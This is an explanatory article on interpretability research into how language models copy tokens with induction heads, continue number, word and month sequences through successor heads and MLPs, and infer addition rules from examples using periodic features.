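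An induction head can continue "1 2 3 1 2" with "3", because "3" followed "2" earlier. It has nothing to match in "1 2 3", because the current token, "3", hasn't occurred before. Even a false match could only promote a number already in the prompt, so it couldn't promote "4". Copying the difference between neighbouring numbers would give "4", but a head that copies tokens doesn't do that.

In the prompt "Poland : Warsaw, Japan : Tokyo, China :", the current token is the colon, which has appeared twice before, followed once by "Warsaw" and once by "Tokyo". A head that matched only the current token would therefore promote both wrong answers. If the examples included "China : Beijing", a head that matched the last two tokens could copy "Beijing", but here the answer has to come from the model's weights.

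Real induction heads can also use inexact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit can give weight to partial matches and blend predictions from longer and shorter stretches of context. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched by meaning. One was active on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on positions with the correct category. But every label it needed was already in the prompt. For the capitals prompt, a similar head might match China with Japan and attend to "Tokyo", but some other component would still have to produce "Beijing".

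### When induction heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens turned out to depend on how the models were trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of text chunks the model processes between weight updates) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each chunk). They fitted this formula for the number of training tokens before induction heads appear:

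$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and about 407 million for a batch size of 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, roughly 780 instead of 2,800. Model size was not a significant predictor. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, although the largest model Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had 350 million. The correlation somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the observed token count is the number of updates multiplied by batch size and chunk length, which are also the formula's predictors.

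Whether induction heads form depends on the repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues separated how often "A" recurs after an earlier pair "A B" (frequency) from how often "B" follows it again (reliability). They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed whenever reliability was 0.3 or higher. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the values reversed, but copying "B" after a repeated "A" is usually correct only in the first case.

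Some developers build a deep model by duplicating the layers of a shallower one during training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) traced most of the strongest induction heads in the final 3-billion-parameter models to early ones that this process had copied and trained further. The number of such heads therefore depends on the training method as well as the text.

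### Adding copying practice to the training text

If induction heads make in-context learning work, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained four versions of each model. One saw only ordinary text. The other three also saw snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by the same tokens, which were in the original order for one version, in reverse order for another, and in either order at random for the third. The chance of inserting a snippet before each ordinary text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. At each size, all four versions had the same number of updates and the same amount of computation.

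The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers in the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but not in those with 1 billion. The snippets made almost no difference to average scores on 14 standard benchmarks. The models were also tested on 19 simpler tasks with ten examples each, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The four versions performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the version trained only on ordinary text was clearly best.

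Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores. They describe these as the top 2% in each layer, with a minimum of one, which at these model sizes means one head per layer: 12 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 30 of 720 in the largest. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, with the change after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads in brackets.

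| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both kinds | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads lowered every model's average score, most of all for the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced redundant induction heads, which the models depended on less. The smallest model is weak evidence for this because removing random heads improved its score by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The largest drop was less than a quarter of the score. The average combines tasks whose answer is in the prompt with tasks whose answer isn't, so it can't show how much induction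 heads contribute to naming capitals.

The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. With snippets, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, where lower is better) was 14.9 instead of 14.1 at 1 billion parameters and about 26 instead of 21.8 at 0.13 billion. Because computation was held fixed, the snippets displaced some ordinary text, which may account for part of the difference.

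A model with more induction heads doesn't necessarily copy better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. They had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but reproduced random sequences better.

### Training without copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried the opposite intervention. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but for one model they left out the loss on any token that copying could predict, which was 31.7% of tokens. In "A B C A B", for example, the last "B" wouldn't count toward the loss, because the pair "A B" had already occurred. That model still received the repeated text as input, but it wasn't trained to predict the repeats.

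The targeted omissions reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model, and only one of the 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 updates, copying accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% with random omissions and 13.3% with targeted omissions.

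Şahin and colleagues then gave the models tasks with five examples each. They call a task extractive if the answer is in the prompt and abstractive if the model has to supply it. They repeated the comparison with a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 1B, ordinary | 1B, copying suppressed | 2.8B, ordinary | 2.8B, copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
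| Choose the first of three items | 94.9 | 19.1 | 72.3 | 32.6 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 61.4 |
| Item to next item | 12.4 | 26.7 | 14.7 | 26.2 |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |

Suppressing copying ruined performance on the extractive task but improved it on both capitals and next items, possibly because copying makes wrong answers more likely, as it would if an induction head promoted "Warsaw" and "Tokyo" after the last colon. The averages are close partly because some of the "abstractive" tasks have only a few possible answers, so the examples often include the right one by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples with the right answer, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model fell to 15.1% and the other model rose to 22.1%.

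The measure in which Olsson and colleagues found a jump evidently reflects copying much more than the ability to do a new task from examples. The ordinary model showed the same jump, but the model with suppressed copying didn't, although it learned the abstractive tasks at about the same time. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared.

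Some copying remained, so the experiment can't rule out that a weak form of it helps. A stricter version also left out near-repeats, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and made copying accuracy 89% lower than in the ordinary model. The model trained this way still scored 29.1% on capitals, almost the same as the ordinary model, but its average over the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, perhaps because the stricter rule also removed useful training signal. The main comparison used one training run per model, but two more pairs of runs on different hardware showed the same pattern.

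Previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism, may have wider uses than the second half. Ablating two of them cut the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, and models can use them for other purposes, such as combining the tokens of a split word. On the abstractive tasks, heads with high prefix-matching scores mattered less than function-vector heads, which carry information about the task.

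## Continuing number, word and month sequences

To continue "1 2 3", a model has to detect that the items are in order, find the latest one and produce its successor, which it can't do by copying. Lan and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for the components that do this with numerals, number words and months. They found a few attention heads that matter for all three, and an MLP in layer 9 that seems to do most of the computation that turns the latest item into the next one.

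### The prompts and the pruning

A typical prompt runs "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3." and so on, ending with another name and "born in". Other prompts describe items that someone lost or finished. Lan and colleagues generated 1,536 prompts per task and used the same sentences for all three tasks, changing only the sequence members. The numerals stopped at 12 to match the months. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), which reuses two of these tasks, uses the number words to check that a component doesn't depend on digit tokens.

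Lan and colleagues kept only sentences for which GPT-2 Small gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one, so their results describe how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

The corrupted prompts contained random items of the same kind, and the last two were never consecutive. Lan and colleagues then pruned the model with the alternating sweeps and 80% threshold described earlier. This left 14 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads for numerals, 19 for number words and 13 for months. They then used the same threshold to prune unneeded connections between the remaining components.

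### Following "1 2 3" through the circuit

In layer 1, head 1.5 links items of the same kind, so at the position of "3" it attends to the earlier numerals. In layer 4, head 4.4 does something similar, but only if the items are in order. Lan and colleagues distinguished the two heads using prompts in which the months were in calendar order and the numerals were shuffled. Head 1.5 still linked numerals to numerals, whereas head 4.4 linked only the months. Neither head linked names to names, so they don't respond to just any pair of similar words. These roles are inferred from attention weights, which show where a head gets its information but not what it does with it.

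Head 7.11 receives information from both these heads and moves it to the last position, attending more to recent sequence members than to early ones. In "Madison born in", the last token is "in", so some component has to bring the sequence information there. In the bare prompt "1 2 3", the last token is "3" itself, so less information has to be moved. *One is 1* (L, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a hackathon report that preceded the study and shares an author with it, compared the two kinds of prompt. The main difference was in heads 7.11 and 8.11. Head 7.11 also acts as a previous-token head throughout the prompt, so it may do something more general than move sequence members.

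In layer 9, head 9.1 attends strongly to the latest member, "3", and raises the logit of "4". To test which tokens the head promotes, Lan and colleagues passed single numerals through its value and output matrices and converted the result into logits. For 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97, the next numeral was among the top five tokens, compared with an average of 3% across all heads. The input numeral was also among the top five in 59% of cases. For "78", the top three were "79", "80" and "81". The head evidently raises the logits of several numbers just above its input, not only the next one.

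MLP 9 comes directly after head 9.1. Lan and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the top token was the last member of the sequence after layer 8 and the next member after layer 9. This was true of 99.7% of numeral prompts, 91% of number-word prompts and 97% of month prompts, as well as every bare numeral sequence from "1 2 3 4" to "8 9 10 11". For "1 2 3", the top token should therefore be "3" until layer 8 and "4" from layer 9.

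A change between those two readings could come from layer 9's attention heads or its MLP, but other experiments point to the MLP. When L and colleagues patched whole attention layers and MLPs, the effects peaked in layer 9, at about 0.6 of the clean score for the MLP and 0.2 for attention.

Given "August", head 9.1 promotes "eighth" and "ninth" instead of "September", yet removing it considerably worsens performance on the month task. The head may supply a position in the year, which MLP 9 then turns into a month. Number words show a similar pattern in at least one case. After "six seven eight nine", the top token was "10" at layer 9 and became "ten" only at layer 11, so the number may have been determined before its written form.

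### What each component contributes

The table shows the percentage change in the logit difference after removing one component from the pruned circuit. The figures in brackets are for removing it from the full model. The published results for individual MLPs cover only the full model.

| Component | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | −44.3 (−4.6) | −78.7 (−91.9) | −52.1 (−29.9) |
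| Head 1.5 | −27.8 (−14.3) | −18.7 (−38.0) | not in circuit (−13.2) |
| Head 4.4 | −33.2 (−13.1) | −34.1 (−52.1) | −73.2 (−54.4) |
| Head 7.11 | −41.6 (−47.2) | −44.8 (−61.5) | −45.4 (−46.6) |
| Head 9.1 | −34.9 (−8.8) | −27.7 (−29.9) | −43.0 (−44.0) |
| MLP 0 | (−62.6) | (−96.0) | (−84.8) |
| MLP 9 | (−71.3) | (−84.1) | (−84.0) |

Head 9.1 looks important for numerals in the pruned circuit, but the full model loses only 9% without it. Other components probably compensate, and pruning had already removed some of them. The full model loses 71% without MLP 9, so for numerals the MLP matters far more than the head.

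Two of the large effects, those of head 0.1 and MLP 0, probably have little to do with counting. Head 0.1 detects repeated tokens, and these prompts contain many repeated phrases. MLP 0 matters on any task, and Lan and colleagues suggest that it acts as an extension of the table of token vectors.

The choice of corrupted prompt may also affect which heads appear important. L and colleagues used "1 2 3 3" as the corrupted version of "1 2 3 4" and restored one head at a time. Head 9.1 had the highest recovery, 0.21, while heads 4.4 and 7.11 had slightly negative values. Lan and colleagues report that their most important components stayed the same when they tried repeated and reordered members, so the results may differ because L and colleagues restored single heads instead of pruning, or because they left out the filler words.

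### Successor heads in other models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads like 9.1 in many models. Their test doesn't need a prompt. They take one token, such as "Monday", and compute the logits that a head would produce if it attended only to that token:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

From right to left, $W_E$ looks up the token's vector, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a head that scores above one half is called a successor head.

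The test tokens come from eight series: numerals up to 200, number words up to twenty, "first" to "tenth", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and letters. Counting each item once, about two thirds are numerals, so a head could qualify on numerals alone without being able to handle months. The score isn't comparable with the 87% for head 9.1, because Lan and colleagues required the successor to be among the top five tokens of the whole vocabulary.

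Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Such heads are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the runner-up. GPT-2 Large had no successor head, although it is several times the size of GPT-2 Small.

To test how much successor heads matter in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list. In all 64, removing the direct contribution of head 12.0 lowered the correct token's logit more than removing that of any other head. They conclude that successor heads are mainly responsible for the correct answer on such prompts. But they compared only heads, so an MLP may contribute more, as MLP 9 seems to in GPT-2 Small. The result also doesn't show that the model would fail without head 12.0.

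Head 12.0 has uses besides succession. In random passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (".

A more recent comparison, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), tested three models on sequences of five numbers, ordinals, days or months. Accuracy was 79% for Pythia 1B, 81% for OLMo 1B and 76% for OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for each token. The paper used attention patterns to search for successor heads. In OLMo and OLMoE, the top candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the latest item, as a successor head should. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% on the token before that item. The paper takes this to mean that Pythia 1B continues sequences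 by a different mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the search found a previous-token head, since attention alone can't show whether a head promotes the successor.

### Features that recur every ten numbers

Gould and colleagues found that a head in Pythia-1.4B turns numerals into their successors without using a separate rule for each of 200 numerals. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, on the first MLP's output vectors. For each numeral, they then found the direction whose removal most harmed the head's prediction of the next numeral. Numerals with the same last digit tended to share this direction. For each last digit, the most common direction covered an average of 58.5% of the numerals ending in that digit.

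These directions are called mod-10 features because they depend on the remainder after dividing by ten. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". Gould and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a linear probe trained only on numerals. It gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 other tokens, including months, ordinals and Roman numerals. The eight failures included "January", "December" and three of the seven days.

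They also edited the features directly. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head promote "eighth", as it does for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for numerals from 20 to 29. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. When they tried to turn 35 into 33, for example, the result was about ten too high, because the head promotes numbers above its input more strongly than numbers below it. The mod-10 features can't explain this bias, so the head must also use other information about size. The edits didn't work for days of the week or letters.

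*A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) found similar features in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2 Small. The model continued sequences of 30 consecutive numbers, such as "147 148 149 ...", almost perfectly. DistilGPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so without its attention heads and MLPs it would usually repeat the last number. With the MLPs and only six heads intact, its accuracy was still 0.86.

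Teplica then looked at the most important 0.5% of MLP neurons. In about a third of them, activation depended mainly on the last digit. One neuron in layer 1 responded much more strongly to numbers ending in 1. In another third, activation varied slowly with the size of the number. One of these neurons was active mostly for numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140. Together, the two types could identify a number by its last digit and rough size, but the study doesn't show that the model combines them this way.

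The six heads came from an experiment that replaced states from one consecutive sequence with states from another, which preserved the information that there was a sequence. When Teplica used random numbers instead, head 2.4 became very important, though it had almost no effect in the first experiment. It attends mainly to the number one below the current one, and less to the numbers 11, 21 or 31 below. Like head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small, it probably helps detect that the numbers are consecutive.

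### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 Small on a related task with many right answers. The model was given sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is valid. It assigned valid endings a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid ones.

Attention heads and MLPs have broadly the same roles in this circuit as in the one for sequences. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the "32" and copy it to the last position, and MLPs 8 to 11 make later years more likely. Head 9.1 and MLP 9 are in both circuits. MLP 9 must identify a single next item for sequences, whereas here MLPs 9 and 10 make every larger number more likely. MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50 years, perhaps because few wars last longer.

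Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving every other part of the model sentences in which the first year ended in "01". The circuit kept 89.5% of the original score. When they gave those sentences to the circuit instead and the original sentences to the rest of the model, the score fell to −36.6 percentage points. No single neuron in MLP 10 could make the comparison, but adding together the outputs of the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons produced a rough version of it.

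The circuit also works on other kinds of prompts. On prompts about the price range of a luxury good, it kept 88.9% of the score. On rising but irregular lists of years, it kept only 67.8%, and adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 Small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and leaves its start year blank, the model predicts a start after the end. Hanna and colleagues couldn't determine whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up memorised lists of later years, and placed the mechanism somewhere between the two. The same question applies to how MLP 9 produces the next item in a sequence.

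### Do numerals, words and months share a circuit?

The circuits left after pruning share far more heads than expected by chance. Of the 14 heads in the numeral circuit, 13 are also in the number-word circuit and 8 are in the month circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads and one head, respectively. The numeral circuit shares only two heads with the 26-head circuit for the John and Mary sentence, about as many as expected by chance.

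Lan and colleagues also ran each task on the circuits found for the other tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with states from corrupted prompts. The table gives the logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.0 | 48.4 | 113.5 |
| Number words | 87.4 | 81.1 | 103.6 |
| Months | 43.7 | 32.4 | 80.3 |
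| John and Mary | −6.7 | −15.8 | −9.2 |

The three circuits are related but not interchangeable. The numeral circuit continues months better than the full model does, probably because some of the heads it leaves out make the right answer less likely. But the month circuit gets less than half the full model's score on numerals. It also does worse on months than the numeral circuit, which is possible because more than one circuit can fit the same task and the pruning stops near 80% without searching for the best one.

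Some types of sequence share fewer components than others. In the hackathon report, days of the week had mostly the same top heads as numerals, but six of the top ten heads for letters were different. Lan and colleagues found only a few shared components for letters, decreasing sequences and greater-than sentences.

More direct evidence of sharing comes from a larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses its ordinary addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. The mechanism uses number features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every twelve. This resembles what head 9.1 and MLP 9 may be doing with "August" in GPT-2 Small, but the task is different and the model is more than 60 times as large.

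### The matching heads in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues repeated the pruning on Llama-2-7B with bare sequences and a single backward sweep. The circuits for the three tasks each had 80 to 100 components. Three heads stood out, and the table shows the percentage change in performance after removing each head from the circuit.

| Head | Closest match in GPT-2 Small | Numerals | Number words | Months |
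|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 4.4 | −29.2 | −21.3 | −12.9 |
| 16.0 | perhaps 7.11 | −27.0 | −14.2 | −13.7 |
| 20.17 | 9.1 | −56.8 | −40.0 | −27.3 |

Head 5.25 links sequence members only when they are in order. Head 20.17 attends to the latest member. Its successor score of 33.3% is well below head 9.1's but far above the Llama-2-7B average of 0.46%. The match for head 16.0 is doubtful because its role is unclear from its attention pattern.

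Lan and colleagues next tested whether the sequence heads also matter for other number problems. They removed all the heads in one circuit, between 80 and 90 of the model's 1,024, by setting their outputs to zero. As a control, they removed 100 random heads and averaged the results over 50 such sets. Each row of the table gives the percentage of 50 prompts that the model got wrong after the removal.

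| Prompt | Numeral heads removed | Number-word heads removed | Month heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 3 |
| Steps of 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Steps of 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Steps of 10 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Steps of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 98 | 100 | 100 | 32.8 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96 | 92 | 94 | 20 |
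| One-digit addition | 62 | 46 | 92 | 15.6 |
| One-digit subtraction | 72 | 46 | 74 | 12.4 |

Lan and colleagues take these results as a sign that sequence continuation, addition and subtraction share circuits. The gap is very large, but random heads are a weak control because pruning selected the sequence heads for the damage caused by removing them, whereas most random heads matter little for any particular prompt. Like head 0.1 and MLP 0 in GPT-2 Small, some of the selected heads may be necessary for almost any text. Setting more than 80 such heads to zero could damage the model in general, causing it to fail at sums along with everything else.

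A better control would remove equally important heads from a circuit for an unrelated task. Another would check whether the model can still name capitals without its sequence heads. Without such a test, the table can't show whether the tasks share a number mechanism or whether removing the heads damages the model in general.

The random sets also excluded only the 16 heads that all three circuits share. The numeral circuit has 86 heads, so a random set would contain about 7 of its other 70. This flaw biases the comparison against the claim, because it makes the random sets more harmful than they should be.

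The model still got more than half of one-digit sums right without its number-word heads, which is some evidence against a complete breakdown. But these sums are also easier, so the model may still get them right after more damage.

Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 should do less general damage. On questions that asked for the month a given number of months later, removing them made 37% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% for three random heads. On questions that asked for the date a given number of days later, the figures were 24% and 9%. The wrong answers were often still sensible in form. For example, when asked for the date 26 days after August 19th, the model answered September 12th instead of September 14th. Errors like this suggest that the removal damaged the calculation rather than the model's language ability in general. However, the effect is much smaller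 than in the table, and each test had only about 40 questions.

### Where sequence continuation fails

GPT-2 Small failed to continue sequences of number words past twenty, even when Lan and colleagues gave it the start of the next word ("twenty" or "twenty-"). The circuit for number words therefore covers only a short range, and the month circuit can cover only twelve items.

Two consecutive items at the end of a prompt are often enough for the model to continue a simple sequence. L and colleagues found that it barely succeeded on sequences like "2 4 6", where it has to infer the step size, even with six or more items. It also failed on many letter sequences, so the researchers had only seven usable prompts.

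Llama-2-7B continues "uno dos tres" correctly, but after "dos tres cuatro cinco" it produces the numeral "6" instead of "seis".

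## Inferring a numerical rule from examples

A model can continue "1 2 3" using an order it learned in training. To complete "5→8, 1→4, 2→" with "5", it has to infer from the examples that it should add 3, since "2→" alone doesn't show how much to add. A successor head helps little here because it promotes the next item regardless of the examples.

Most of the evidence on how models infer a numerical rule comes from models of about 7 billion parameters or more, probably because smaller ones often fail. GPT-2 Small barely managed to continue "2 4 6". *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by giving them five examples of adding a fixed number between 1 and 30. Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of about 3 billion parameters, got 64% of queries right, and its instruction-tuned version got 50%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached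 87% and Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba, 91%. These scores are for separate pairs of numbers, and a model may handle a progression such as "4 7 10 13" differently, even though it also requires adding a fixed number.

### Numbers as points on circles

Language models seem to represent numbers largely through periodic features, which repeat at regular intervals as the number grows. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, such a feature can be written as a pair of coordinates:

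$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

This is the position of a hand on a clock with $T$ marks. With a period of $T = 10$, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, so the hand shows the last digit. Adding 3 moves the hand three marks. From 8, it passes 0 and stops at 1, the last digit of 11.

A clock with a period of 10 can't distinguish 11 from 21, but one with a longer period can. Clocks with short periods can also be combined to identify a number's last digit. A clock with a period of 2 shows whether the number is odd, and one with a period of 5 shows the remainder after dividing by 5. An odd number with a remainder of 3 must end in 3. The mod-10 features that Gould and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B fit this scheme.

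Combining a line that represents a number's overall size with a circle gives a helix. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) uses helices to describe how the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J adds two numbers. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads restored more than 80% of the effect of patching all of them. The heads that mainly handled the sum were in layer 19 or later.

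Small models have periodic features too. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read numbers from 0 to 999 in six models, including Llama 3.2 1B. Each probe assigns a sine wave to each of its features and picks the number that best fits all the waves. Accuracy was above 80% at most layers, and most of the failures were at the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers, so the format of the number seems to change little from layer to layer.

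Štefánik and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. The experiments below all use artificial prompts, so their results may not apply to ordinary text.

### The heads that carry "add k"

Hu and colleagues chose addition because the query number alone gives no clue to the rule. In a task such as naming a celebrity's career, a model might infer the task from the name alone. Their prompts have the form "5→8#1→4#2→", with inputs from 1 to 100.

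They looked for heads whose outputs could replace the examples. For each $k$ from 1 to 30, they averaged each head's output at the final arrow over 100 prompts. They then added a weighted sum of these averages to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples, such as "2→", about a third of the way through the network:

$$v_k = \sum_h c_h\, a_{h,k}$$

Here $a_{h,k}$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts that add $k$, and $c_h$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The sum is a function vector, which makes the model do the task without examples. An optimiser adjusted the weights to make the model's answers correct, and a penalty on the total weight pushed most of the weights towards zero.

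In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 33 of the 1,024 heads had weights above 0.2 after optimisation, and the rest were below 0.01. Simply adding the outputs of these 33 heads gave 85% accuracy without examples, compared with 87% for the ordinary prompts. An earlier method, which ranks heads by their individual effects, reached 31% with the same number of heads. The optimised weights also worked on five values of $k$ that Hu and colleagues had left out of the search.

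Some of the 33 heads might carry only general information, such as that a number comes next. To find those that carry $k$, Hu and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing heads' outputs with their averages over all 30 values of $k$. When only heads 15.2, 15.1 and 13.6 kept their $k$-specific outputs, accuracy was still 79%. It fell to 61% with two of them and 21% with one.

Replacing the three heads' outputs with the averages on ordinary five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. A model with no information about $k$ would have to guess among 30 values and should get about 3% right. Other components must therefore also carry the rule, or take over when these heads fail.

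The procedure also picked out three heads in each of the other models. In the table, "three heads" means only these heads kept their specific outputs, and "best single head" means Hu and colleagues multiplied one head's output by the factor that worked best. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | Five examples | Three heads, no examples | Best single head, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
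| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 70 | 95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50 | 60 | 78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87 | 79 | 85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 29 | 29 |

Both 3-billion-parameter models did better with the added vector than with real examples. The vector is an average over 100 prompts, so errors in extracting $k$ from any one prompt largely cancel, and multiplying the vector strengthens the signal. This suggests that Llama-3.2-3B can add $k$ quite reliably when the signal is clear, and that it errs mainly in extracting $k$ from five examples.

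Qwen-2.5-7B is the best of the four models at the task, but three heads account for little of its performance. Two of those heads behave differently for $k$ from 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30, instead of varying periodically. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits.

### Six dimensions for k

Each head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces a vector of 128 numbers before applying its output matrix. Hu and colleagues compared the 30 average vectors for each of the three heads and found that six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. Discarding everything outside these directions lowered accuracy only from 79% to 76%.

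Hu and colleagues could convert the six coordinates into waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. That fit is not strong evidence by itself, because they searched over many periods and had only 30 values of $k$ to fit. A wave with a period of 50 completes little more than half a cycle between 1 and 30, so here it is just a gradual measure of size.

Their interventions are more convincing. When they kept only the directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in head 15.2, the model usually got the last digit right even when the answer was wrong. When they removed those directions, it usually got the last digit wrong. Removing only the period-2 direction, which separates odd from even numbers, had little effect, perhaps because the period-10 directions also distinguish them.

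Other experiments find that a model can hold a rule in a few dimensions. In the month problems of *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which state the number to add, swapping an eight-dimensional part of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream between two problems changed the number the model added, as intended, in 97.5% of tests. For ordinary addition, the best swap used 15 dimensions and worked in only 63.8% of tests. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) also recovers most of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts from a small subspace, but notes that the full circuit need not be low-dimensional.

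Models don't always use the periodic form. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes transformers trained specifically to add $k$. With 4, 8 or 16 possible values of $k$, the vectors for the different rules lay on a straight line. With 32, they formed a small helix, with odd and even values on separate arcs.

### How the examples add up

A head's output at the final arrow is a sum over earlier positions, so Hu and colleagues could split it into contributions:

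$$\text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, W_{OV}\, z_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on position $t$, $z_t$ is the residual stream there, and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The largest contributions came from the answers in the examples, such as the "8" in "5→8".

They tested what each answer contributed by using prompts whose examples followed different rules. In "5→8#1→3#2→", for instance, the "8" should contribute "add 3" and the "3" should contribute "add 2". Each answer's contribution matched the difference within its pair. The subtraction must therefore happen at the answer's position before these heads read it. The heads then add up the results, weighted by attention. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) likewise finds that a model's signal for a task is roughly a sum over the examples, with clearer examples weighted more heavily.

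However, the examples' contributions are not independent. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each of five examples signalled the right $k$ and correlated these strengths for all ten pairs of examples. In head 15.2, the negative correlations summed to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27, for a total of −1.74. The lowest possible total for five quantities is −2.5, so the tendency toward negative correlation is strong. Two of the three heads in Llama-3.2-3B showed the same tendency.

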